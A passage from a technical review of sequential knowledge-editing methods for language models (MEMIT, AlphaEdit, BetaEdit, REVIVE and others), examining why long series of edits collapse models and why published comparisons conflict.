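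ROME also did less damage than MEMIT here, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the reverse. Their random series included disabling edits, which ended ROME's runs early, while the ordinary series excluded every fact known to cause a disabling edit. MEMIT may therefore have lasted longer in their tests more because it resists disabling edits than because its damage accumulates more slowly. This evidence comes from only one model and 107 edits, though, and MEMIT did less gradual damage than ROME to GPT-J.

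The other models behaved similarly with hard facts, and most combinations of model and method led to collapse within 60 edits. MEMIT did not collapse GPT-2-XL, but most of its edits failed. Constrained fine-tuning raised GPT-J's perplexity only from 50 to 269, well below the collapse threshold of 1,000. When Yang and colleagues switched to the 469 facts in HardEdit, constrained fine-tuning did break GPT-J, raising its perplexity to 2,109. On the same facts, MEMIT raised GPT-2-XL's perplexity to 545 at most, but only 1.28% of its edits succeeded.

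Why a series of hard facts breaks Llama-2-7B under MEMIT is less obvious, since no single MEMIT edit breaks it. One possible reason is that subjects such as Spain and Xbox appear in more than one hard fact. Edits to the same subject have nearly the same key, so their updates would act on the same inputs.

### Interference between edits

Edits to different subjects can also affect one another, and the algebra of ROME shows how. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, extended ROME's formula from one edit to a series. Let $k_i$ be the key of the $i$-th edit and $r_i$ its residual, the gap between the wanted value and the current one. After $n$ edits, the layer's output for any other key $x$ has moved by

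$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i, x)\, r_i, \qquad p(k_i, x) = \frac{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k_i^{\top}C^{-1}k_i}.$$

The coefficient $p$ measures how much two keys overlap. It is 1 if $x$ is the edited key and 0 if the two keys are perpendicular after rescaling by $C^{-1/2}$. Edits would leave other facts unchanged only if $p$ were zero for every pair of keys.

The formula also explains why old edits suffer most. Every later edit disturbs the first one, while nothing disturbs the last.

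Hu and colleagues measured the overlap between keys in several families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama-2 and Llama-3, and found it in every layer of every model. Most values of $p$ were close to zero, but a few were much larger. Bigger models had less overlap. The researchers attribute the overlap to superposition, in which a network uses nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. Some overlap is unavoidable once there are enough facts. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, so at most 14,336 keys can be perpendicular to one another.

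Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason long series fail. The algebra proves that overlapping keys make edits disturb other outputs, but not that this disturbance is what breaks the model. Measuring the overlap in unedited models can't establish that either. Hu and colleagues also argue that the interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. But the values of $p$ average about zero, so many of the shifts should partly cancel. If their directions were unrelated, the sum of $n$ shifts would be only about $\sqrt{n}$ times as long as one shift. The sum would grow faster only if the shifts pointed in similar directions.

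The directions of the shifts are the main concern of Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*. They write the update for a single fact as $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$. The vector $\beta_i$ determines how strongly an input triggers the update, and $\alpha_i$ is what the update adds to the output. For the key $k_e$ of edit $e$, they define the noise from the other edits as

$$\text{noise}_e = \Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i k_e\Big\|^2 - \|\Delta_e k_e\|^2.$$

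This key triggers update $i$ with strength $c_i = \beta_i^{\top}k_e$. The noise is the sum of $c_i c_j\,\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j$ over all ordered pairs of edits $(i, j)$ except $(e, e)$.

The noise is large when $k_e$ triggers updates meant for other facts and those updates push the output in similar directions. For ROME, $c_i$ equals the overlap coefficient $p(k_i, k_e)$, so both papers describe the same interference. *DeltaEdit* adds the factor $\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j$, which determines whether the shifts cancel or build up.

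Cao and colleagues tracked the noise while applying CounterFact edits in sequence to GPT-2-XL and Llama-3-8B. Edit success fell as the noise rose, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. A threshold makes sense because a small shift in the output usually leaves the model's top answer unchanged. By itself, though, this correlation doesn't show that the noise caused the decline, since anything that grows with the number of edits would also have risen as edit success fell.

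AlphaEdit's updates respond much less to other facts' keys than MEMIT's do, but AlphaEdit also deteriorates in a long series. Cao and colleagues therefore changed the output directions, forcing each new $\alpha$ to be nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones whenever the accumulated shift was large. Zhang and colleagues later tested this change with 3,000 single CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. It raised the neighbourhood score from 64.4% for AlphaEdit alone to 78.7%, and edit success from 93.8% to 98.6%. Because this experiment altered the suspected cause, it is better evidence that shared output directions do harm, although it did not measure general ability.

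### Growth of the edited matrix

The norm of the edited matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, also grows as updates add up. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. The norm grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and about twofold with AlphaEdit, and it never fell from one measurement to the next.

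An oversized matrix can drown out the rest of the model because of the way a transformer combines its layers. The vector that leaves the last layer is a sum,

$$h^{L} = h^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} a^{l} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} m^{l},$$

where $h^0$ is the token's initial vector, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules in layer $l$. If a few of these vectors become much longer than the others, the sum points almost entirely in their direction. The model also rescales the running sum to a standard size before each module reads it, so a very long vector from one layer shrinks every other layer's share of what the next module receives.

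Gupta and colleagues measured these shares on 30,000 Wikipedia examples. In the unedited Llama-3-8B, layer 8 contributed about 1% of the combined length of all the modules' outputs. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The five layers edited by MEMIT accounted for 85% in total. The researchers call this "importance hacking" and argue that larger outputs help the edits succeed by overriding the rest of the model, until the model can no longer use what its other layers compute.

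Norm growth is not always harmful. In a companion paper, *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that norms also rose when Llama-2-7B was trained further on 20 billion tokens of Python code, and when it was fine-tuned with or without LoRA, but the model did not break. They suggest that it stayed healthy because all its matrices grew together, whereas an editor enlarges only a few. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by enlarging an edited model's other matrices to match.

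The companion paper also examined what later layers receive. After 2,000 ROME edits to GPT-2-XL, the running sum at layer 40 was only about half its original length. Gupta and colleagues had trained simple classifiers to recognise which layer of the unedited model a vector came from, with almost 100% accuracy. On the edited model, the classifiers made systematic mistakes just after the edited layer, so the vectors had moved to regions previously occupied by vectors from other layers. Accumulation may not be the only cause, because about seven of 2,000 random edits to GPT-2-XL with ROME's original code should be disabling.

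#### What happens when the growth is limited

To test whether growth causes the loss of general ability, the 2025 study of 10,000 edits added a penalty to MEMIT's objective, proportional to $\|\hat W - W_0\|_F^2$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix. On Llama-3-8B, the penalty raised edit success after 10,000 edits from 49.7% to 85.7%, and the model kept its task scores for much longer. This is causal evidence that something the penalty suppresses was harming the model.

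Size may not be the only thing it suppresses. The penalty adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the matrix that MEMIT inverts:

$$\Delta = (V_1 - W_0K_1)\,K_1^{\top}\,(\lambda_p K_0K_0^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda_n I)^{-1}.$$

Here $K_0$ holds ordinary keys, $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values, and $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_n$ set the strength of the two safeguards. The extra term matters most in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, where the other terms are small and MEMIT would otherwise make its largest changes. The penalty therefore changes the direction of an update as well as its size.

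The penalty also left part of the problem unsolved. The entropy of Llama-3-8B's generated text, which falls when a model repeats itself, was 367 with the penalty and 373 without it. The penalty helped MEMIT much more than it helped AlphaEdit or EMMET (a version of ROME that handles batches), so norm growth can't be the whole explanation for every editor.

Gupta and colleagues identify overfitting as a second cause. For facts it already knew, an unedited Llama-3-8B gave the right answer an average probability of 49%. After an edit, the new answer's average probability was 77% with MEMIT and 99% with EMMET. The search for the new value had continued long after the new answer became the most likely one. When the researchers stopped the search as soon as the new answer was the top prediction in every context, MEMIT's edit success after 10,000 edits rose from 49.7% to 65.8%, entropy rose from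 373 to 561, and general ability lasted longer. With EMMET, stopping early made no clear difference to general ability. Stopping early probably also keeps the new value closer to the original, which makes the update smaller, so the benefit may come partly from slower growth. On Llama-3-8B, the researchers needed both changes to preserve task scores through all 10,000 edits.

#### Why the collapse can be sudden

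*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop that could explain why models edited with MEMIT break abruptly, which steady growth in the weights would not explain on its own. Larger weights lead the editor to produce longer value vectors, which require larger updates, and these increase the weights further. The paper reports another intervention, which breaks this loop by tying the length of each new value vector to a reference from the original model. Models then withstand substantially more edits.

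*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) derives limits on how fast the norm can grow with different kinds of editor. If the editor ignores earlier edits, the norm can in the worst case grow in proportion to the number of edits. It grows at most logarithmically if the editor includes earlier edits in its penalty, and it stays bounded if the result is equivalent to making all the edits in one batch. The measured norms followed the same order over 10,000 single edits. The gap between MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B is also consistent with these limits, because AlphaEdit's formula includes the keys of earlier edits and MEMIT's does not.

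Zhang and colleagues recorded the norm of one GPT-J matrix during editing with MEMIT. It rose 53-fold in the first 2,000 edits but less than fourfold in the next 8,000. This suggests that the norm grew fastest around the collapse, since GPT-J broke after about 1,400 MEMIT edits in the experiments from 2024. However, those experiments made edits one at a time, while Zhang and colleagues made them in batches of 100.

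The growth was also very uneven. Over the full 10,000 edits, the norm rose about 200-fold, while the sum of the absolute weights rose less than sixfold. Scaling up the whole matrix would have raised both by the same factor. A gap this large is possible only if a small share of the weights became enormous and accounts for most of the growth. The squared ratio of the sum to the norm gives a rough count of the weights that matter, because it equals exactly $m$ when $m$ weights have equal size and all others are zero. This count fell from about 42 million, out of 67 million weights, to about 35,000.

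### Damage to the dominant singular directions

Zhang and colleagues argue that the directions of the accumulated change explain the collapse better than its size does. They use the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_r \ge 0.$$

Each part takes the component of the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs the result along $u_i$. The parts act independently because the $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The dominant singular directions are the $u_i$ and $v_i$ with the largest $\sigma_i$, and the matrix amplifies inputs along these $v_i$ the most.

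#### Where general ability is concentrated

In the first experiment, the researchers rebuilt feed-forward matrices of Llama-3-8B using only the parts with the largest singular values. They measured energy as the sum of the singular values, rather than the usual sum of their squares. The top parts, which held 5% of the energy, recovered about 62.6% of the model's original performance on four GLUE tasks.

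This suggests that a small part of each matrix accounts for much of the model's performance, but the figure is hard to interpret because the tasks have so few possible answers. If the intact model scored 80% on a yes-or-no task, guessing would recover 62.5% of that score. The rebuilt model must still have been producing usable answers, since a badly broken one scores near zero in this evaluation, but it is less certain how much ability it kept beyond that. A test such as LAMBADA, where guessing scores zero, would be more convincing.

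#### Equal changes in different directions

The second experiment is stronger because it changed the weights deliberately and kept the size of the change fixed. Zhang and colleagues divided the singular directions into ten groups, each with a tenth of the energy, and added random changes that acted on one group of input directions at a time. Changes to the top two groups sharply reduced GLUE scores, while changes to the bottom three had little or no effect.

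Part of the reason may be that ordinary inputs lie mostly along the dominant directions. Suppose a random change of norm $\epsilon$ acts on a group $G$ of input directions. For an input $x$, the expected squared change in the output is

$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}(v_j^{\top}x)^2,$$

or $\epsilon^2$ times the average squared component of $x$ along those directions. If ordinary inputs had equally large components in every direction, all ten changes would disturb the output by the same amount.

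To address this point, a second version of the experiment used random changes that sent all inputs to one group of output directions. The expected size of the disturbance was then the same for every group, but changes to the dominant directions again did much more harm. Later layers therefore seem more sensitive to changes in those outputs. However, the top groups contain fewer directions, because each direction carries more energy, so the same disturbance is more concentrated.

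The two versions are good causal evidence that the direction of a change matters when its size is fixed. In Anand's Qwen experiments, norm-matched noise left MMLU almost unchanged, which also suggests that size alone does not determine the damage. But random changes show only where a matrix is vulnerable, not whether real edits do their damage there.

#### Twenty rounds of MEMIT

To see what real edits do, Zhang and colleagues used MEMIT to apply 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. After each round, they measured the cosine similarity between the dominant parts of the edited and original matrices, taken as a whole. They also measured the similarity between a single dominant singular vector of the edited matrix and each of the original matrix's singular vectors.

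Edit success and GLUE scores were stable for about 10 rounds, then fell rapidly, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The dominant part as a whole stayed close to the original at first, but its similarity to the original dropped sharply after about round 15. The individual vectors turned more gradually and were nearly perpendicular to their original directions by round 20. With AlphaEdit, the same changes happened more slowly. Over 10,000 edits, the highest similarity to any original vector fell below 0.3, and GLUE scores collapsed after about 8,000 edits.

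These trends are parallel, but their timing does not fit a simple causal explanation. The model was already deteriorating several rounds before the overall similarity dropped sharply. If damage to the dominant directions caused the decline, a little damage must have been enough. That is possible, given how sensitive those directions were in the perturbation experiments, but something else could have started the decline.

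There is a further difficulty in reading the similarity scores. Suppose the edits add a large component unrelated to $W$ and leave everything in $W$ intact. The cosine similarity between the edited matrix and the original is then

$$\frac{\langle W+\Delta,\, W\rangle}{\|W+\Delta\|_F\,\|W\|_F} = \frac{\|W\|_F}{\|W+\Delta\|_F},$$

which is 0.1 if the norm has grown tenfold. The top singular vectors of the edited matrix would also be new ones, because the added component would have the largest singular values. A falling similarity can therefore mean that edits have rotated the original directions, or only that something larger has outranked them.

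#### Protecting the dominant directions

The best evidence that real edits do harm through these directions comes from using the REVIVE filter to keep edits out of them. The dominant vectors then stayed aligned with the originals throughout, as the filter is designed to ensure. More importantly, the filtered editors kept an average of 86% of Llama-3-8B's GLUE performance after 10,000 edits.

The filter also worked on MEND, which computes its updates differently. After 1,000 ZsRE edits made one at a time to GPT-J, MEND's edit success was zero without the filter and 81.2% with it. This suggests that MEND's helper networks, although trained to edit the original weights, can still work after many changes to those weights as long as the dominant directions are preserved. On CounterFact, the filtered edits still generalised poorly, succeeding on only 50.8% of paraphrases.

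Zhang and colleagues conclude that protecting the dominant directions is enough to prevent the collapse. Their experiments support this for the editors and models they tested, but don't establish that damage to those directions is the only cause, because the filter also keeps the matrix small. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, the norm of the GPT-J matrix was 163 with the filter and 20,947 without it. Removing equally large parts of each update in randomly chosen directions would help separate the two effects.

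### How the explanations fit together

Interference, norm growth and damage to the dominant directions are largely descriptions of one process. For single-fact updates $\Delta_i = \alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$, the squared norm of the accumulated change is

$$\Big\|\sum_i \Delta_i\Big\|_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}(\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j)(\beta_i^{\top}\beta_j).$$

The products $\alpha_i^{\top}\alpha_j$ also appear in the formula for noise. If updates tend to respond to the same inputs and push the output in the same direction, the cross terms add up, so the edits interfere with one another more and the matrix grows faster. Once the accumulated change is large compared with the matrix's original singular values, it also determines the matrix's dominant directions. Overfitting contributes from the start of this process by making each $\alpha_i$ longer than necessary.

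The explanations disagree about what an editor has to prevent. If size is the problem, a penalty on growth should be enough, but the penalty helped AlphaEdit only a little, and equal-sized changes did very different amounts of harm. If direction is the problem, an editor could safely make large changes that avoid the dominant directions. No experiment here tests that at the sizes MEMIT reaches, because the filter also prevented the growth. A very large change in a weak direction would presumably still overwhelm the other layers' contributions.

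Papers also disagree about whether a long series of edits must damage a model. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) found that, in a group of recent editors that share a normalisation step, earlier edits could make later ones more stable. The paper compared the same later edits with and without the first half of the series before them. The keys of different facts presumably still overlap in those models, so overlap alone does not make collapse inevitable.

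## Choosing an editing method for many edits

In its original form, MEMIT ruins Llama-3-8B within about 2,000 edits. Most newer methods for long series of edits keep MEMIT's basic step, a least-squares update to a few feed-forward matrices, but restrict what the update may change. Some limit individual weights, singular values or the growth of the whole matrix, while others protect a sample of old keys or the dominant singular directions. A few alternatives leave the original weights unchanged or use ordinary training.

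### Trimming the update: RECT and PRUNE

RECT and PRUNE, both from 2024, reduce an edit's update after the editing method computes it. RECT ranks the entries of the update $\Delta$ by their size relative to the weights $W$ they would change, $|\Delta_{ij}/W_{ij}|$. It keeps the entries with the largest ratios and sets the rest to zero.

PRUNE works on the accumulated change from all the edits so far. It limits every singular value of that change to the largest singular value of the original matrix:

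$$\sigma_i\Big(\sum_t \Delta_t\Big) \le \sigma_1(W) \quad \text{for all } i.$$

The edits then can't amplify any input more than the original matrix amplifies its strongest one.

RECT's weakness, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that it evaluates each weight separately, while general ability seems to depend on directions that involve many weights together. PRUNE limits the change in each direction but not the number of directions that reach the limit. The edited matrices in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 singular directions, so the norm of the accumulated change could still grow to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ times $\sigma_1(W)$.

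RECT and PRUNE both had poor results. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) applied 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. On CounterFact, where a broken model would score about 50%, MEMIT succeeded on 65.7% of edits, RECT on 66.1% and PRUNE on 68.3%. On ZsRE, RECT raised edit success from 34.6% to 86.1%, but PRUNE lowered it to 24.8%. On GPT-J, PRUNE reduced a ZsRE score of 94.9% to almost zero.

The remaining advantage disappears over longer series of edits. When Zhang and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, both methods scored at chance on CounterFact and zero on ZsRE. With edits in batches of 100, RECT's GLUE scores were near zero after 3,000 edits, no better than MEMIT's.

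### AlphaEdit's guarantee and its limits

MEMIT penalises changes to old associations. AlphaEdit tries to make such changes impossible. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the keys to preserve, which Fang and colleagues take from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. Let $P$ be the matrix that projects onto the directions perpendicular to all those keys, so that $PK_0 = 0$. If the editor multiplies its update by $P$ before adding it, then

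$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta(PK_0) = WK_0.$$

The layer's output for every preserved key stays exactly the same for any $\Delta$ and any number of edits, because every update has $P$ as its last factor.

To find $P$, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$. For a unit eigenvector $u$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$,

$$\|K_0^{\top}u\|^2 = u^{\top}K_0K_0^{\top}u = \lambda,$$

so the eigenvalue is zero exactly when $u$ is perpendicular to every preserved key. If $\hat U$ holds those eigenvectors as columns, $P = \hat U\hat U^{\top}$.

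Within this space, AlphaEdit looks for the update that best fits the new facts without disturbing earlier edits. It minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|_F^2 + \|\Delta P\|_F^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|_F^2,$$

where $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the new keys and values and $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. With $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the update added to the weights is

$$RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}.$$

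The editor computes $P$ only once, so AlphaEdit takes little longer than MEMIT.

In practice, there are almost never any directions perpendicular to all the preserved keys. In Llama-3-8B, 100,000 keys will normally span the whole 14,336-dimensional space. No eigenvalue is then exactly zero, and the strict version of the method couldn't make any edit at all. Fang and colleagues therefore treat eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero. Write $\varepsilon$ for this cutoff. The error on the preserved keys becomes

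$$\|\Delta P K_0\|_F^2 = \sum_{\lambda_j < \varepsilon}\lambda_j\,\|\Delta u_j\|^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|\Delta P\|_F^2 .$$

At a cutoff of 0.01, the error can reach a tenth of the update's norm. The same bound applies to the accumulated change, so the guarantee weakens as edits add up. A lower cutoff would reduce the error but leave fewer directions for writing new facts.

The guarantee also covers only the sampled keys. For any other key $x$, the output changes by $\Delta Px$, which can be large. Program code or languages that are rare in the sample might get little protection.

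*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measures the error directly and calls it knowledge leakage. Across 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing and was often larger than MEMIT's. This can happen because MEMIT's objective still penalizes disturbing old keys, while AlphaEdit dropped that penalty on the assumption that $PK_0$ is zero.

### Independent tests of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the released code and confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits. On CounterFact with Llama-3-8B, they measured edit success of 99.3% and a neighbourhood score of 69.0%, compared with 98.9% and 67.9% in the original paper. Their results for GPT-2-XL and GPT-J matched the original about as closely.

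They then continued to 10,000 edits and tested general ability every 1,000. Llama-3-8B's F1 score on MMLU fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1, with a sharp drop after about 5,000 edits. At around the same point, the model's score also dropped on XSTest, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. A long series of factual edits can therefore also damage safety behaviour. Zhang and colleagues similarly saw GLUE scores collapse after 8,000 edits with AlphaEdit.

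The edit success scores from the longer runs are harder to believe. At 5,000 edits, all four models that Suresh and Hariharan tested scored 48% to 49% on CounterFact, which is chance level. At 10,000 edits, GPT-J was back at 97.8% and Llama-3-8B at 69.4%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the drop marks a structural limit shared by the models, but leave open whether GPT-J's recovery is real.

A fault in the 5,000-edit evaluation seems more likely, since further edits would be unlikely to repair a ruined model. The paraphrase scores for Llama-3-8B and GPT-J at 10,000 edits are within four points of those Zhang and colleagues measured. *FedAlphaEdit* (Sugawara and Okada, 2026) reports that AlphaEdit still had an edit success of 97.1% after 5,000 edits to GPT-2-XL, which scored 49.2% in the reproduction.

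Suresh and Hariharan also found that their edited models wrote incoherent text even after 2,000 edits, when the standard scores were excellent. They traced part of the problem to a function in the released code that can misalign prompts of different lengths. Replacing it seemed to fix the unedited models' text but not the edited models' text. They couldn't determine whether the remaining fault lies in the code or in the edits. Fang and colleagues had reported nearly normal n-gram entropy for the same setting, but a model can write nonsense without lowering that measure.

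#### Other architectures

AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with an edit success of 99.8% and a neighbourhood score of 80.0% after 2,000 CounterFact edits. It also worked on the 1B and 3B versions of Llama-3.2, although the 1B version's neighbourhood score fell to 60.0%. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B, edit success was below 50%.

The Phi-3 result is weak evidence against the method. Before any edit, Phi-3 preferred the false answer 46% of the time, compared with 8% to 22% for the three original models. Phi-3's rate is close to chance, which suggests that something was wrong with the test.

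The failure on Gemma-2 looks more genuine, because editing still failed after Suresh and Hariharan corrected a tokenizer fault in the scoring and the unedited model gave sensible probabilities. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward module before adding it to the running sum. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescaling breaks the editor's assumption about how a weight change affects the rest of the model. AlphaEdit's code will probably need adapting for other architectures that its developers did not test.

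#### Merging edits from several parties

Sugawara and Okada studied a case in which several organisations edit copies of one model separately and a server combines the updates. The usual merging rule multiplies each update $\Delta_i P$ by a weighting matrix $M_i$. The result, $\Delta_i P M_i$, no longer ends in $P$, so it can act on preserved keys even if none of the separate updates did. In GPT-2-XL, merging lowered edit success from 97.1% to 79.7% and put about 14% of the update's norm outside the permitted space. A rule matched to AlphaEdit's formula closed most of the gap. Ordinary averaging would also keep the guarantee that edits don't act on preserved keys, because it multiplies each update by a single number.

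### Counting earlier edits: BetaEdit

The original MEMIT ignores earlier edits. A simple change is to add their keys to the matrix it inverts. For the $t$-th edit, with key $k_t$ and residual $r_t$, the update becomes

$$\Delta_t = r_t k_t^{\top}\Big(\lambda K_0K_0^{\top} + \sum_{s\le t}k_sk_s^{\top}\Big)^{-1}.$$

This is the formula for recursive least squares, a standard way of adding data to a regression one point at a time. If the keys and target values stayed fixed, the final weights would be the same as if all the edits had been made in one batch. In practice the keys and values shift, because each edit changes the model used to compute the next one.

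Including the earlier keys made a large difference in tests by Liu and colleagues. Without them, 2,000 single edits reduced both edit success and general ability to the lowest level the tests can measure on Qwen3-4B, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. With them, edit success was 96% to 98%, and Llama-3-8B kept an MMLU score of 59.8. Adding random keys or doubling the weight on $K_0$ instead also slowed the growth of the accumulated change but lowered edit success, so the benefit depends on which keys are used as well as on the extra restraint.

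This mainly requires extra memory. The editor needs to store only the running sum of $k_sk_s^{\top}$, whose size does not grow with the number of edits. For Llama-3-8B, the sum is a 14,336 by 14,336 matrix, which takes up about 0.8 GB per edited layer at 32-bit precision.

BetaEdit combines this history with AlphaEdit's projection and repairs two of its weaknesses. It puts the penalty for disturbing $K_0$ back into the objective. It also recomputes $P$ every 1,000 edits so that the protected space includes the keys of earlier edits:

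$$\Delta_t = R_tK_t^{\top}P_t\,\big(\lambda_2 I + (K_tK_t^{\top} + C^{(t)})P_t\big)^{-1}, \qquad C^{(t)} = \lambda_1K_0K_0^{\top} + \sum_{i<t}K_iK_i^{\top}.$$

The longest test was 10,000 edits, made one at a time.

| After 10,000 single CounterFact edits with BetaEdit | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success (%) | 78.5 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (macro-F1) | 59.2 | 57.4 |
| Neighbourhood prompts answered correctly (%) | 3.8 | 10.2 |
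| The same before editing (%) | 14.0 | 21.8 |

Every other method in the comparison, including RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit, scored zero on these two models. The scoring was strict, counting an answer as correct only if it was the model's top prediction. Judging by MMLU, the models mostly kept their general ability, but they lost more than half of their correct answers about neighbouring subjects.

It isn't clear how much the projection contributes. When Liu and colleagues computed $P$ only once, BetaEdit collapsed on Llama-3-8B within 5,000 CounterFact edits, while MEMIT with the earlier keys, which has no projection, still succeeded on 87.1% of edits. This version of MEMIT is therefore a strong choice, and it is simpler than BetaEdit. BetaEdit's advantage appears between 5,000 and 10,000 edits.

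The method depends on edits having different subjects. When the researchers placed each edit at the last token of the prompt, often a word such as "is" that recurs in many prompts, all three models collapsed within 2,000 edits, with or without history. They expect similar problems when many edits concern the same subject. Anyone updating a dozen facts about each of a few hundred companies should test that case separately.

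### Limiting growth and overfitting: ENCORE

ENCORE stops the search for each new value early and penalises movement away from the original matrix, the two changes that Gupta and colleagues tested in 2025. The penalty also applies in directions that the sampled keys hardly use, so it covers part of what AlphaEdit's sample misses. However, the strength of the penalty needs tuning.

ENCORE preserves Llama-3-8B's task scores through 10,000 edits and needs little compute, since stopping early saves gradient steps and the penalty adds almost no computation to each update. Most of the evidence for it comes from its developers' own tests, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included it in their comparisons.

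### Protecting dominant directions: REVIVE

REVIVE is a filter that works on the output of any editor that changes weight matrices. It uses the singular value decomposition of the current matrix, with singular values $\sigma_i$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_i$. It finds the smallest $k$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\sigma_i}{\sum_i\sigma_i} \ge \tau,$$

with the energy threshold $\tau$ set to 0.10 in the main experiments. It then removes every part of the update that reads from or writes to the first $k$ directions. If $U_k$ and $V_k$ hold those directions as columns, the filtered update is

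$$\Delta_{\text{safe}} = (I - U_kU_k^{\top})\,\Delta\,(I - V_kV_k^{\top}).$$

For every protected direction, $\Delta_{\text{safe}}v_i = 0$, so the edited matrix still sends $v_i$ to $\sigma_iu_i$. Unlike AlphaEdit's guarantee, this one is exact and needs no sample of text. However, it covers directions in the weights rather than facts, so a fact whose key lies mostly outside the protected directions can still change.

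Zhang and colleagues tested REVIVE on GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B with 10,000 edits in batches of 100. Adding REVIVE raised MEMIT's edit success on ZsRE with Llama-3-8B from 0.08% to 83.45%. Another table in the paper gives 86.56% for what appears to be the same setting, so a gap of a few points isn't a good reason to choose one method over another. AlphaEdit's edit success on ZsRE rose much less, from 90.6% to 93.4%.

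They also ran 20,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B and all 19,086 edits in ZsRE. The table shows the loss in locality on CounterFact.

| Llama-3-8B on CounterFact (%) | Edit success | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE, 10,000 edits | 95.6 | 62.2 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE, 20,000 edits | 91.9 | 56.9 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE, 20,000 edits | 97.5 | 57.7 |

Chance on neighbourhood prompts is about 50%, so the model had lost most of its ability to distinguish the original answers from the new ones. It can still be useful, because its GLUE scores after 10,000 edits were good. The edits survived the longest runs, but Zhang and colleagues give no GLUE scores for 20,000 edits, so it is unclear whether general ability survived too.

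A higher threshold protects more directions and improves locality, but weakens the edits. For MEMIT after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, raising $\tau$ from 0.05 to 0.30 increased the neighbourhood score from 59.7% to 71.9% but reduced success on paraphrases from 86.0% to 67.6%. Similarly, after 3,000 single edits, DeltaEdit had better locality than AlphaEdit with REVIVE, but its success on paraphrases was ten points lower.

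The filter adds little time. Editing 100 facts in Llama-3-8B took 829 seconds with it and 814 without. At that rate, 10,000 edits would take about 23 hours. The main reason for caution is that these results come from the method's developers.

### Why published results conflict

Two of the 2026 comparisons used Llama-3-8B and 10,000 ZsRE edits, yet they rank MEMIT and AlphaEdit in opposite orders.

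| Edit success after 10,000 ZsRE edits (%) | Zhang and colleagues, batches of 100 | Liu and colleagues, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.08 | 93.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.6 | 0 |
| RECT | 0 | 0 |
| PRUNE | 0 | 0 |

The MEMIT results most likely differ because the two groups tested different algorithms under the same name. Liu and colleagues added the keys of earlier edits, and their tests show how much this matters. Readers who see "MEMIT" in a table need to check which version was tested.

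AlphaEdit includes earlier keys in both cases, so batch size is the likelier cause. Making 10,000 edits one at a time takes 10,000 updates instead of 100, each based on a model that the previous updates have altered. Scores for ZsRE edits made one at a time consistently decline as the number of edits grows. Zhang and colleagues measured 94.5% after 3,000 edits, and Liu and colleagues measured 84.2% after 5,000 and zero after 10,000. AlphaEdit also seemed to do worse with smaller batches in Anand's runs on Qwen2.5-7B, where it fell to chance on MMLU.

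Differences in scoring explain some of the other contradictions. RECT leaves Llama-3-8B collapsed after 10,000 CounterFact edits in both comparisons, but its edit success is 60.2% in one and zero in the other. Zhang and colleagues use CounterFact's usual, easier definition of success, while Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's top prediction.

Results also depend on the dataset. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, AlphaEdit kept 85.7% success on rephrased ZsRE questions after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, but only 56.9% on CounterFact paraphrases. The unedited model already scored about 35% on ZsRE and under 10% on CounterFact, so the CounterFact edits had to change more of its answers. Real updates probably fall between the two datasets, since they contradict old knowledge but are plausible.

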